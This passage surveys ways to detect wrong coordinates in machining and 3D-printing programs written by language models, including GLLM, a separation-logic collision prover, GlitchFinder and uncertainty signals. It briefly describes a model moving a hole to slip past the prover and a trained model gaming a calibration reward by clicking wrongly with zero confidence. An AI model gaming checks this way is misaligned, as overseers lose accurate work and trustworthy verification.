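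One measurement of the part is enough to find an error that affects every point. If only one position in 1,000 is wrong, measuring 50 at random has a 5% chance of including it.

Some frame errors are noticeable without a measurement. If the model writes coordinates relative to the centre of the plate but the machine's zero is at the corner, three of the four holes miss the plate. If the program is mistakenly set to inches, X90 becomes 2,286 mm, which is beyond the travel of most three-axis machines.

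A small shift is much harder to see from the program alone. LinuxCNC's G10 L2 command sets the origin of a coordinate system, so one wrong G10 line can move all four holes 3 mm to the right and 3 mm up. The distances between the holes are still correct, the diagonals still share a midpoint, and any arcs still pass the radius check. A picture drawn from the shifted zero would look correct. Software that aligns two shapes before comparing them would also miss the error, because aligning them removes the shift. The error shows only in the distances from the holes to the edges of the actual plate, which are 13 mm on the left and 7 mm on the right.

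## Checking a program against rules, paths and proofs

Software can look for a wrong coordinate before anyone cuts metal, but it needs something to compare the program with, and three methods published in 2025 and 2026 each use something different. GLLM, the G-code generator that asks users for missing parameters, measures how far the program's path is from the one the user requested. A method by Lee tries to prove that the tool never touches a clamp or other obstacle. GlitchFinder, a tool for 3D printing, slices the same design in two orientations and compares the results. All three work from the program's numbers, so none would detect that the operator had set the machine's zero in the wrong place.

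### Rules about movement

GLLM, which Abdelaal and colleagues published in January 2025, starts with four checks that need no information about the part:

- every command has to be on a list of recognised commands, so G022 fails
- no lines may follow M30, which ends the program
- the program may not use G0, the rapid move, while the tool is cutting
- when drilling, X and Y may not change below a set safe height

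If a program fails, GLLM returns the error message to the language model, which tries again until a program passes or it reaches a maximum number of attempts.

The last two rules guard against expensive mistakes, since moving a drill sideways while it is 8 mm deep can snap it. To apply them, the software has to track what the machine is doing. GLLM uses commands such as those that start the spindle and the feed to judge whether the tool is cutting. A drill keeps turning between holes, so a rule based on the spindle alone would reject the correct version of the four-hole plate program, which makes a rapid move (`G0 Z10`) after starting the spindle (M3). The G81 line contains Z-8, but the drilling cycle ends with the drill back at Z10, so software that took Z-8 as the drill's position would wrongly reject the move to the second hole. The plate program also ends with M2, which a search for M30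 wouldn't find.

The simulator in *MillBill* removes material during rapid moves just as it does during cutting moves, so a rapid move into the part shows up as damage.

Even a perfect version of these rules would accept a program that drills the plate's third hole at Y40 instead of Y50, because the drill still travels there at a safe height, goes straight down and comes straight up.

### The distance between two paths

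To check positions, GLLM first has the user confirm the intended path. A language model extracts the starting point, toolpath, depth and other parameters from the request, and GLLM draws the path in two dimensions. Once the G-code is ready, GLLM measures the Hausdorff distance between the program's path and the confirmed one.

The Hausdorff distance measures how far apart two sets of points are. For each point in set *A*, find the nearest point in set *B*, and keep the largest of these distances. Then do the same from *B* to *A*. The Hausdorff distance is the larger of the two results:

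H(*A*, *B*) = max( max over *a* in *A* of d(*a*, *B*), max over *b* in *B* of d(*b*, *A*) )

Here d(*a*, *B*) is the distance from *a* to the nearest point in *B*.

On the four-hole plate, three holes match exactly. The misplaced hole at (90, 40) is 10 mm from the nearest requested hole, at (90, 50). The distance is the same when measured from the requested hole to the nearest drilled one, so H is 10 mm. If the program leaves out the third hole, every drilled hole matches a requested one, so measuring from drilled holes to requested holes gives 0. Measuring from requested holes to drilled holes gives 40 mm, because the nearest drilled hole to (90, 50) is at (90, 10), so H is 40 mm. Measuring only from drilled holes to requested holes could therefore miss an omission like the lost pocket in the aluminium car part.

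| Program | Hausdorff distance | Within 0.1 mm? |
|---|---|---|
| Third hole at Y40 | 10 mm | No |
| Third hole missing | 40 mm | No |
| Extra hole at X50 Y30 | 44.7 mm | No |
| All four holes written 3 mm too far right and up | 4.2 mm | No |
| Z-80 instead of Z-8 | 0 | Yes |
| Correct program, but the operator set zero 3 mm off | 0 | Yes |

The distance depends on the worst point, so one hole 10 mm out of place can produce a distance of 10 mm even in a program with a thousand holes. A score based on overlapping volume would hardly change.

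Z-80 passes because the published algorithm extracts only X and Y from the program. The drill would go through the plate and into the machine table, but the distance would still be zero. The algorithm's steps don't mention units either, so a program in inches might pass.

A distance between sets of points also ignores their order, which is mostly harmless for drilling but not for milling. Suppose the cutter should follow the edge of the plate from (0, 0) through (100, 0), (100, 60) and (0, 60), then back to the start. If the program swaps the second and third points, the cutter crosses the plate diagonally twice, but H is still zero. H is also zero if the program stops at (0, 60) and leaves the last side uncut, because the missing final point only repeats the first.

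Arcs have the same weakness. In the quarter-circle from (60, 30) to (50, 40), changing G3 to G2 sends the cutter the other way, through three quarters of the circle. The end points don't change, so comparing X and Y values doesn't reveal the error, and the arc still passes the controller's radius check.

The comparison can even fail a correct program and pass a wrong one. If the user describes the outline of a part, a correct program moves a 10 mm cutter along a path 5 mm outside it. Each corner of that path is about 7 mm from the matching corner of the outline, so the program fails. A program that doesn't account for the cutter's radius follows the outline exactly and passes. The check therefore works only if the user has described the path of the cutter's centre.

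H is also zero if the language model misreads the request and the user confirms the wrong path. The only outside check on the requested coordinates is the user looking at GLLM's drawing.

When a program fails, GLLM gives the model the distance. From a value such as 10 mm, the model can tell that something is wrong with the plate but not which hole is wrong.

### What counted as a success

Abdelaal and colleagues tested GLLM on six tasks. Five were milling tasks: a square, a hexagon, an irregular shape, a circle, and a rectangular pocket with two round islands left standing. The sixth was drilling a grid of holes. They used four language models: GPT-3.5, Zephyr-7B, CodeLlama-7B and a small StarCoder model they had trained further on G-code. They averaged the results over five runs.

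When the models worked from the user's plain description, CodeLlama and StarCoder succeeded about 80% of the time. Adding passages from G-code and machine manuals lowered all four models' success rates. When the prompt listed the extracted parameters in a fixed structure, CodeLlama and StarCoder succeeded every time, and most of the other results were also 100%. The circle and the pocket needed the most rounds of correction.

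These figures show how often a program passed GLLM's own tests. The model also used the results of those tests to fix its code, so it could keep revising until nothing failed. A square milled at the wrong depth, or a circle cut in the wrong direction, could count as a success. The paper includes pictures from CAMotics, an open-source program that simulates cutting material along the path, but the success rates don't depend on them. Users have to download the code and load it into CAMotics themselves.

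The structured prompt also makes the task easier because it already contains the toolpath, so for a square the model mostly has to copy coordinates into G-code. If each run produced one program per task, a perfect record is 30 successes in 30 attempts, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10%.

For the pocket, GLLM splits the request into three shapes, generates and corrects the code for each, and joins the resulting programs. Joining them adds moves from one shape to the next that weren't in any of the separate programs. If one of these moves is at the wrong height, it could cut through an island.

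### Treating space like computer memory

GLLM has no information about clamps. *Separation Logic for Verifying Physical Collisions of CNC Programs* (Lee, 2026) accounts for them using separation logic, a method for proving that software doesn't misuse memory. Its central operator is ∗, and the statement *P* ∗ *Q* is true only if *P* and *Q* describe parts of memory that don't overlap. The proof therefore fails if two parts of a program are assigned the same memory cell.

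Lee applies this to physical space. The method, published in May 2026, divides the machine's workspace into cells, each of which is in one of four states: tool, environment (clamps and other fixtures), stock or empty. A collision is then a cell that both the tool and an obstacle claim. A second paper by Lee combines this prover with GLLM. The combined system would check each move in five steps:

1. The software multiplies each coordinate by a whole number μ and rounds down, so the cell for *x* is ⌊μ*x*⌋. In millimetres, μ = 1 makes the cells 1 mm wide and puts Y50.37 in cell 50. With μ = 10, the cells are 0.1 mm wide and the same position is in cell 503.
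2. It lists the cells that the tool passes through. For a cutting move, it takes a straight line and adds the tool's shape at every position. For a rapid move, it uses the whole box between the start and end points, because some machines don't follow a straight line at top speed.
3. It adds a safety margin of ε cells in every direction, to allow for a tool that bends or lags behind its commands. With ε = 2, a tool 10 cells wide counts as 14 cells wide.
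4. The prover tests the resulting set of cells, *V*. A rapid move passes only if *V* contains no environment and no stock. A cutting move passes if *V* contains only stock and empty cells, and the stock in it then becomes empty.
5. If a move fails, the software finds the smallest box around all the contested cells. It sends this box to the language model along with the line number and an instruction to avoid that space.

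In Lee's sample message, a cutting move to X50 Y50 Z-5 on line N045 has hit an obstacle. The message contains the bounds of the conflict (45 to 55 in X and Y, −10 to 0 in Z), an instruction for the model to rewrite lines N040 to N050, and a suggestion to raise the tool before moving it sideways.

### A clamp over the third hole

Suppose the operator has clamped the top right corner of the four-hole plate. Measuring in centimetres with μ = 1 keeps the numbers small and makes each cell a 10 mm cube. The drill fills one cell, with no safety margin. The plate is 10 mm thick and fills layer −1, just below the surface. The clamp fills cell (9, 5, 0) on top of the plate, from X90 to X100, from Y50 to Y60, and from the surface to 10 mm above it.

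Lee's rules cover G0 and G1 but not drilling cycles, so someone first has to write out G81 as separate moves. For the third hole, the prover then finds:

| Move | Correct hole at Y50 | Wrong hole at Y40 |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid move across at Z10 | Ends in (9, 5, 1), empty | Ends in (9, 4, 1), empty |
| Rapid move down to Z2 | Enters (9, 5, 0), clamp: proof fails | Enters (9, 4, 0), empty |
| Cutting move down to Z-8 | Not reached | Enters (9, 4, −1), stock: allowed |

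The prover is right about collisions in both cases, but it rejects the correct hole, at Y50, because the drill would hit the clamp there, and accepts the wrong one, at Y40, because the drill would miss the clamp.

The feedback could make things worse. The language model would receive an instruction to keep out of the box from X90 to X100 and Y50 to Y60, but the hole belongs there, so changing the route won't help and the operator has to move the clamp. A model that follows the instruction literally could get the program past the prover by moving the hole to Y40.

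The prover can't reject this, because its rule for cutting moves allows the tool to remove any stock. The final condition for the whole program specifies only where the tool ends up. Everything else is represented by the logical constant *true*, which any shape satisfies, so a program that drills no holes would pass.

Lee could add a fifth state for metal that has to remain. The hole at Y40 would then fail the check, because it removes part of the finished plate. To catch a missing hole, the final condition would also have to require empty cells at the four correct positions. Both changes need the shape of the finished part, which the collision check doesn't use.

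### How far the proof can be trusted

Some real collisions can pass the proof. Lee rounds the tool's position and its shape down separately before adding them. With 1 mm cells, a tool at X10.6 with a radius of 4.6 mm reaches X15.2, but the rounded numbers give 10 + 4 = 14. If a clamp starts at X15.1, the prover puts it in cell 15 and finds no overlap. A safety margin of one cell prevents this error.

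But the margin causes a different problem with uncut metal. Under the rules in the second paper, a cutting move marks every cell in the padded path as empty, including cells the real cutter never reaches. Suppose a program mills two parallel slots with a 2 mm wall between them, and the margin is also 2 mm. The prover then marks the whole wall as empty. A later rapid move from one slot to the other at full depth passes the proof, but the cutter hits the wall at top speed. Using the padded tool to check for clamps and the tool's real size to remove stock would avoid this.

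The proof can also fail when nothing is wrong. A diagonal rapid move that clears a clamp fails if any part of the clamp lies in the box between the move's end points. On a machine that follows the straight line, this is a false positive, although Lee describes the feedback as free of them. The feedback can also include free space in the area it marks as contested. If one move hits clamps at both ends of the plate, the smallest box around the contested cells includes all the free space between the clamps.

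Neither paper tests the full loop. The first works through a one-dimensional example with cells numbered 0 to 10, in which a rapid move to X9 runs into a clamp in cells 8 and 9. For the second, Lee ran the step that reads geometry from a STEP file on a reference part from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and it listed 139 surfaces. That paper reports no program that a language model wrote or corrected with the prover's help, although its conclusion says that the architecture "successfully yields" verified toolpaths. It describes experimental validation as ongoing and leaves a comparison with VERICUT, a commercial simulator, to future work.

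The published script for reading STEP files prints a centre and radius for cylinders and spheres but no position for flat surfaces, so locating a rectangular clamp would need more code. A STEP file records where the designer put the clamp. If the operator moves it 10 mm and nobody updates the file, the proof doesn't apply to the actual setup.

I'm not convinced that the proof adds much to a good simulation of a single program. Before the prover starts, the software has replaced every variable with a fixed list of cells, so the prover only checks whether the lists overlap. A simulator that divides space into cells can do the same. The logic may be more useful when the workspace changes, because a proof about one move stays valid if the change is elsewhere. That could save time in a workshop that often rearranges its clamps, but Lee hasn't measured the time saved.

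### Slicing a design twice

3D-printing programs usually come from a design that they can be checked against. In September 2025, He and colleagues presented GlitchFinder, which uses the design to test whether a slicer has produced a program that matches it. GlitchFinder relies on an invariant, a property that should stay the same when something else changes. If you turn a design on its side, slice it and turn the result back, you should get the same shape as from slicing it upright.

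GlitchFinder first reconstructs the shape that each program would print. It represents every line of plastic as a rectangular block. With a 0.4 mm nozzle and 0.2 mm layers, a line 10 mm long becomes a block of 10.4 × 0.4 × 0.2 mm. Subtracting one set of blocks from the other would show any difference exactly, but He and colleagues found this too slow for large designs. GlitchFinder instead fills each block with evenly spaced points, 1,575 for this line if the gap is 0.1 mm. The test is then

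*r*(*P*) ≈ *P*′

where *P* is the set of points from the upright design, *P*′ is the set from the turned design, and *r* turns the first set to match the second. The two are only approximately equal, because the layers run through the object in a different direction and build its curves and edges from different lines.

GlitchFinder compares the two sets by Hausdorff distance, as GLLM does. A single distance for the whole object wouldn't show where the fault is, so GlitchFinder divides the space into small boxes, calculates a distance for each, and colours the boxes to make a heat map. In early tests, the distances fluctuated because rounding can put a point near the edge of a box into the next one, so GlitchFinder now also searches the neighbouring boxes for the nearest point.

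The same approach works for moving or scaling a design. He and colleagues chose rotation because it involves trigonometry and seems to expose more errors. Turning a design about the vertical axis exposed fewer errors because the slicer still cuts it into the same layers. They therefore turned each design 90° about the two horizontal axes.

### Fifty faulty designs

He and colleagues collected 50 designs that had failed to produce correct programs, almost all from user forums and bug reports. Twelve had features too small to print properly, 33 had gaps in their surfaces, and five had surfaces facing the wrong way, which can make a slicer fill in a hole. GlitchFinder highlighted the faulty area in all 50. Each test took 3 to 34 minutes, much less than the estimated printing time for most designs.

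This result is impressive, but it doesn't show how often GlitchFinder would raise a false alarm. The researchers knew that all 50 designs were faulty, and they chose the point spacing and box size that worked best for each. They tested only six sound designs. The heat maps for these also had dark areas, such as around the edge of a round hole, so someone still has to look at a second graph to tell these areas from real faults. On that graph, the distances in sound designs formed a roughly symmetrical hump, while faulty designs had a few boxes with much larger distances.

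GlitchFinder can also compare programs from two slicers. On 52 designs, the 50 faulty ones and two others, Cura and PrusaSlicer produced similar programs for 12 and clearly different ones for 40. To see which program was wrong, the researchers had to compare both with the design by eye. Agreement between slicers doesn't show that their programs are correct. All 12 designs with similar programs came from the set known to slice badly, so the two slicers had evidently made much the same mistakes, which a comparison would have missed.

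Automatic repairs need checking too. He et al. ran two repair programs on 37 of the faulty designs. MeshLab fixed two completely and introduced new defects in four, while Meshmixer fixed three and introduced new defects in at least 11.

GlitchFinder can't detect a mistake in the design itself. If a language model writes CAD code for the four-hole plate and mistakenly puts the third hole at Y40, both slicings have the hole there and the test passes. The rotation test also needs a design and a slicer, so it can't check G-code that a language model wrote from a description.

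GlitchFinder could be adapted to check a language model's edits, although He and colleagues tested it only on slicers and repair programs. If a user asks a chat model to move a printed shape by 10 mm in X and 20 mm in Y, software could reconstruct both versions, move the second one back and compare them. The infill that Claude-2 lost from the S-shape in 2023 should show up as a block of missing points. GPT-4's doubled cylinder had only half the plastic it needed, but it would pass the equivalent test for scaling because GlitchFinder gives every printed line the same width and height, however much filament the program specifies.

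## Detecting errors without a reference shape

GLLM compares a program with a path the user has confirmed, and GlitchFinder compares it with a design. Someone who has only a written description and the model's code can't make either comparison. They can only check how much probability a model assigned to each number, whether it gives the same answer again, and whether a second model gives that answer too. These signals can pick out uncertain numbers, but they miss mistakes the model makes every time. Most of the evidence on these signals comes from screen clicks and ordinary Python programs, not machined parts.

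### The probability of a number

A language model assigns a probability to each token, so it also assigns one to every number it could write. According to *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* (2026), the probability of a whole number is the product of its digit probabilities:

P(number) = p(*d₁*) × p(*d₂* | *d₁*) × … × p(*dₙ* | *d₁* … *dₙ₋₁*)

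Here p(*d₂* | *d₁*) is the probability of the second digit once the model has written the first. The method writes all numbers with the same number of digits. In ordinary text, the same position can be written as 50, 50.0 or 50.00, which splits its probability among three strings.

A more serious problem is that, as with latitudes, text is a poor guide to distance: 49.99 shares no digit with 50.00 but is only 0.01 mm away. Suppose two models give these probabilities for the third hole on the four-hole plate, which belongs at Y50:

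| Number | Distance from Y50 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.00 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 49.99 | 0.01 mm | 0.38 | 0 |
| 40.00 | 10 mm | 0.02 | 0.40 |

Both models assign a probability of 0.60 to the first digit, 5, and to the whole number, so neither figure distinguishes them. They differ in the total probability they assign to numbers within the 0.1 mm tolerance, which is 0.98 for model A and 0.60 for model B, whose hole has a 40% chance of being off by 10 mm.

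Users can make this calculation only if they can see the probabilities. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) reports that interfaces from OpenAI and DeepSeek return the logarithm *l* of a token's probability *p*, so *p* = *eˡ*. According to the study, uncertainty calculated this way is probably slightly too low, partly because some answers take several tokens and a proper calculation would cover every possible sequence of tokens.

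Averaging token probabilities over a whole program hides a doubtful digit. If a program has 300 tokens and the model gave one digit a probability of 0.4 and every other token a probability of 1, the average is 0.998. The method also depends on the model writing the coordinate itself. When a code-writing agent calculates positions in Python, the printed coordinates have no token probabilities, and any doubt lies in a plus or minus sign many lines earlier. If a model has already settled on Y40 in its reasoning, it will probably give Y40 a probability near 1 when copying it into the code.

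### Four answers that agree on the wrong hole

Repeated answers don't have these limits, because software can run each program and compare the positions that come out. It should compare them by distance, not as text. Take a plate 100 mm long and 60 mm wide with one hole, 10 mm in from the top and right edges. The operator has set zero at the lower left corner, so the hole belongs at X90 Y50, but the request doesn't mention the origin. A model answers five times:

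| Answer | Position | Origin the model assumed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | X40 Y20 | Centre |
| 2 | X40.0 Y20.0 | Centre |
| 3 | X39.99 Y20 | Centre |
| 4 | X40 Y20.01 | Centre |
| 5 | X90 Y50 | Lower left corner |

The five answers all differ as text, but software that groups positions within 0.1 mm of each other puts four in one group and the fifth on its own. The software should also limit the width of a group, because a chain of points 0.09 mm apart could link positions that are far apart. A majority vote then picks X40 Y20, which is on the plate but 58 mm from the correct position. Averaging is no better, since it gives about X50 Y26, which is not among the five answers.

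Wang, Fan and Wang (2026), in *SafeGround*, turn such groups into a single uncertainty score. They developed it for points on a screen and score each group by how densely the answers cluster there. With each group's share of the answers in place of its density, the score is:

*U* = 0.6(1 − Σ*pᵢ*²) + 0.2*H* + 0.2*A*

*pᵢ* is the share of answers in group *i*, and *H* is the entropy of the shares, scaled so that an even split gives 1. *A* is 1 − (*p₁* − *p₂*)/*p₁*, which is high when the two largest groups are nearly equal. *U* is 0.39 for shares of 0.8 and 0.2, and would be 0.88 for five answers in five different places. A *U* of 0.39 indicates fairly low uncertainty, even though four of the five answers give the same wrong hole. *U* would be the same if four answers had been right and one wrong.

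Voting makes the more common answer even more likely to be chosen. If each answer has an 80% chance of using the right origin, a majority vote of five answers is right 94% of the time. If the chance is 20%, the vote is right only 6% of the time, which is worse than asking once. Similarly, Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers for the column in Innsbruck agreed closely on the wrong point.

The minority answer is still useful. It differs from the others by 50 mm in X and 30 mm in Y, exactly half the plate's length and width, which suggests that the answers use different origins. If the software shows both groups of answers instead of only the majority, the user has a reason to check where the origin is.

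Disagreement can also be harmless. Klassert notes that an ambiguous programming task can produce varied answers that are all correct. Two programs may drill the same four holes in a different order, so the software has to compare the sets of holes, for instance by Hausdorff distance, instead of comparing the programs line by line. Repetition also costs money when each answer is a full agent run. At *MillBill*'s limit of $2 per part, ten answers could cost $20.

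### Confidence in a click

The best evidence on uncertain coordinates comes from models that operate computer programs. The model receives a screenshot and an instruction, and returns the point to click. A click is correct if it lands inside the right button or icon, so the allowed error depends on the target's size.

In *Enhancing Trustworthy GUI Grounding via Self-Critiqued Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested models on ScreenSpot-Pro, a set of tasks with small targets in professional software, including CAD programs. The models were overconfident in both their token probabilities and their stated confidence. The researchers grouped clicks into bands by confidence and averaged the gaps between each band's confidence and accuracy. The average gap was between 0.48 and 0.63 for three existing models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, at 0.63, hits the right target about 27% of the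 time on this benchmark. If it was overconfident in every band, its average confidence was about 90%.

They then trained a model to state a confidence with each click, rewarding it most when that confidence matched a target that is 1 at the centre of the button, falls towards the edges and is 0 outside. This cut the gap to 0.249. Part of the remaining gap may come from the target itself, which is only about 0.14 at the middle of a button's side, even though a click there is correct. The training also needed a reward for correct clicks. When the researchers rewarded only matching confidence, the model learned to click in the wrong place and report a confidence of zero, and its accuracy fell to 2.1%.

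Wang and colleagues sampled ten clicks per instruction from six models, grouped the clicks by location to score uncertainty, and tested how well the score separated right clicks from wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong click gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The score's AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.82 across the six models. For each of the four models that also provided token probabilities, it was 0.02 to 0.05 higher than the AUROC of the average token probability.

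To decide which clicks to accept, they set a cut-off on the uncertainty score using a fifth of the examples, for which they knew the right answers. The user chooses the largest acceptable share of wrong clicks among those accepted, and the method finds a cut-off that should keep the share within this limit with 95% confidence. In the main results, the strictest limit is 34%, and one model couldn't meet any limit below 46%. The guarantee holds, but a workshop could hardly accept one misplaced hole in three. Some wrong clicks had low uncertainty, and no cut-off can remove those without removing correct clicks too.

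### Asking a second model

Wang and colleagues passed the uncertain clicks to a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro. In the best case, Holo1.5-7B alone was right 52.4% of the time, Gemini alone 53.3%, and the two together 58.7%. The combination beat both because the models tended to fail on different screens. The gain depends heavily on the pair. For the other five models, the best combination scored between 0.2 points below and 1.9 points above Gemini alone.

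Gemini gave a new answer instead of reviewing the first one. For a coordinate this is probably better, since two reviews by different models still missed many of the planted errors described earlier. A second model that works only from the request has to produce its own number, and software can measure the distance between the two numbers. This is double entry, the method that worked best for people typing data.

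A second model's answer is an independent check only if that model doesn't share the first one's assumptions. If a request for a plate doesn't specify the origin, for example, both models may put it at the centre. The five near-identical shape scores on the clevis in Parametric CAD Bench v3 suggest that even models from different developers can share such assumptions.

### Signals inside the model

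In a master's thesis submitted in May 2026, Klassert tested whether a model's internal activations (its hidden states) indicate that its code is wrong. Four open models each wrote ten programs for every task in LiveCodeBench, which has 1,055 algorithm problems, and BigCodeBench, which has 1,140 tasks that use Python libraries. Test suites determined which programs were correct. Klassert then trained small classifiers, like the probes described earlier, to predict from the activations at a single token whether the program had passed its tests.

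| Model | AUROC, LiveCodeBench | AUROC, BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct (32B) | 0.85 | 0.73 |

These are each model's best results on BigCodeBench tasks written as short instructions. The state at or near the end of the program usually worked best, and combining states from many tokens did not consistently improve results. On a separate set of Qwen3-Coder programs, the classifier judged 85.3% correctly, compared with 82.7% for the best method based on the model's output probabilities. A classifier trained on algorithm problems did worse on library tasks, with AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.65.

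Klassert also tried to find faulty lines. In programs known to be wrong, at least one of the three most suspicious lines was faulty in 81% of cases for Qwen3-Coder and 71% for GPT-OSS. Picking three lines at random would still have succeeded in 59% and 38% of cases, respectively, because many of the programs had several faulty lines. Flagging individual lines was unreliable when correct and faulty programs were mixed together.

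The thesis has no geometric category. The closest is BigCodeBench's visualization tasks, which use plotting libraries and the map-drawing library folium, but the thesis doesn't report wrong positions separately. It is unknown whether one wrong digit among 2,000 coordinates would leave a readable trace at the end of a program. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a reason for doubt in *MoMaTune*. They changed single digits in records of physics measurements and measured how far a small Qwen model's internal representation moved. Changing the first decimal digit has 1,000 times the numerical effect of changing the fourth, but it moved the representation only about twice as far. Further training on numerical records raised the ratio to about 18.

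Reading a model's hidden states can also replace some repeated sampling. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, had Llama-2-7B continue each series of numbers 100 times. Probes could estimate the spread of those answers from the hidden states before the model had written a digit. This saves time, but it only measures how much the answers vary, so a model that always picks the same wrong origin would still look certain. Both methods need access to a model's internals, which users of Claude or GPT-6 don't have.

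### Comparing a program with the machine's display

A machine's display is a source of information outside the model. Hashem Pour, Mahjourian and Nguyen (*Few-Shot VLM-Based G-Code and HMI Verification in CNC Machining*, December 2025) gave GPT-4.1 a G-code program and a screenshot from the control panel of a lathe, a machine that spins the workpiece against a cutting tool. The model had to read three lights. One shows whether the collet, which grips the workpiece, is clamped, and the other two show whether the X and Z axes are referenced, meaning the machine has found their home positions.

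The prompt contained the rules. A command that starts the spindle requires a clamped collet, and a move in X or Z requires that axis to be referenced. Each of the eight scenarios had one faulty and one valid program, making 16 pairs of program and screenshot:

| Scenario | Collet clamped | X referenced | Z referenced | Fault in the faulty program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No | Rapid and cutting moves in the same line |
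| 2 | Only with the valid program | No | Only with the valid program | Invalid command |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Several errors |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Coordinate that isn't a number |
| 5 | No | Yes | No | Feed command without a value |
| 6 | No | Yes | Yes | Unknown code |
| 7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Empty motion command |
| 8 | No | No | No | Unsafe feed |

The researchers ran the test with and without seven worked examples in the prompt, and with and without an added close-up of the lights. The next table gives the number of correct answers out of 16.

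| Question | No examples | No examples, close-up | Examples | Examples, close-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the G-code valid? | 14 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Does it fit the machine's state? | 11 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| Is the collet clamped? | 11 | 11 | 5 | 8 |
| Is X referenced? | 10 | 12 | 12 | 15 |
| Is Z referenced? | 11 | 12 | 13 | 12 |

With examples, accuracy on whether the program fits the machine's state rose from 62.5–68.8% to 75%, which is one or two more pairs and could be chance. GPT-4.1 got worse at reading the collet light. It was right on 5 out of 16, fewer than the 9 it would have scored by always answering "clamped". GPT-4.1 was an old model even then, and a current one would probably read the lights better. Ordinary software could also check whether a light is green and apply the three rules.

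None of the planted faults was a wrong position. A program that turns a shaft to 30 mm instead of 20 mm is valid G-code, and all three lights can be green while it runs. Referencing an axis doesn't confirm that the operator set the workpiece's zero point correctly. A model could check this if the display showed the active zero point and the model were also given the intended one.

### Which wrong coordinates would stand out

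Since none of these studies tested repeated answers on machining programs, the following table is a prediction from how each mistake arises.

| Mistake | Probable pattern in repeated answers | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| Occasional slip in arithmetic | One answer differs from the rest | Usually |
| Dimension missing from the request | Scattered values, or the same round number each time | Sometimes |
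| Place recalled imprecisely | Scatter around a shifted point | Scatter only |
| Origin not stated | Groups a fixed distance apart, or full agreement | Sometimes |
| Same feature left out every time | Full agreement | No |
| Operator set zero in the wrong place | Full agreement | No |

The second row is less favourable than it may seem, because a model could easily invent the same 10 mm radius five times in a row. The models that furnished kitchens kept to round numbers in this way, using only multiples of 5 cm. A checklist of required dimensions, like GLLM's, would catch the missing radius more reliably.

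Testing these predictions would require parts with known dimensions, even though the finished method wouldn't need them. Researchers could have a current model program each of *MillBill*'s 100 parts ten times, group the positions by distance, and count how many wrong positions the disagreement between programs reveals. They would need to count mistakes shared across a part's programs, such as a wrong origin, separately from scattered ones, because a method could do well on average and still miss every shared mistake. They would also need to count false alarms, since a machinist who has to recheck 50 correct holes for each wrong one will soon stop checking.
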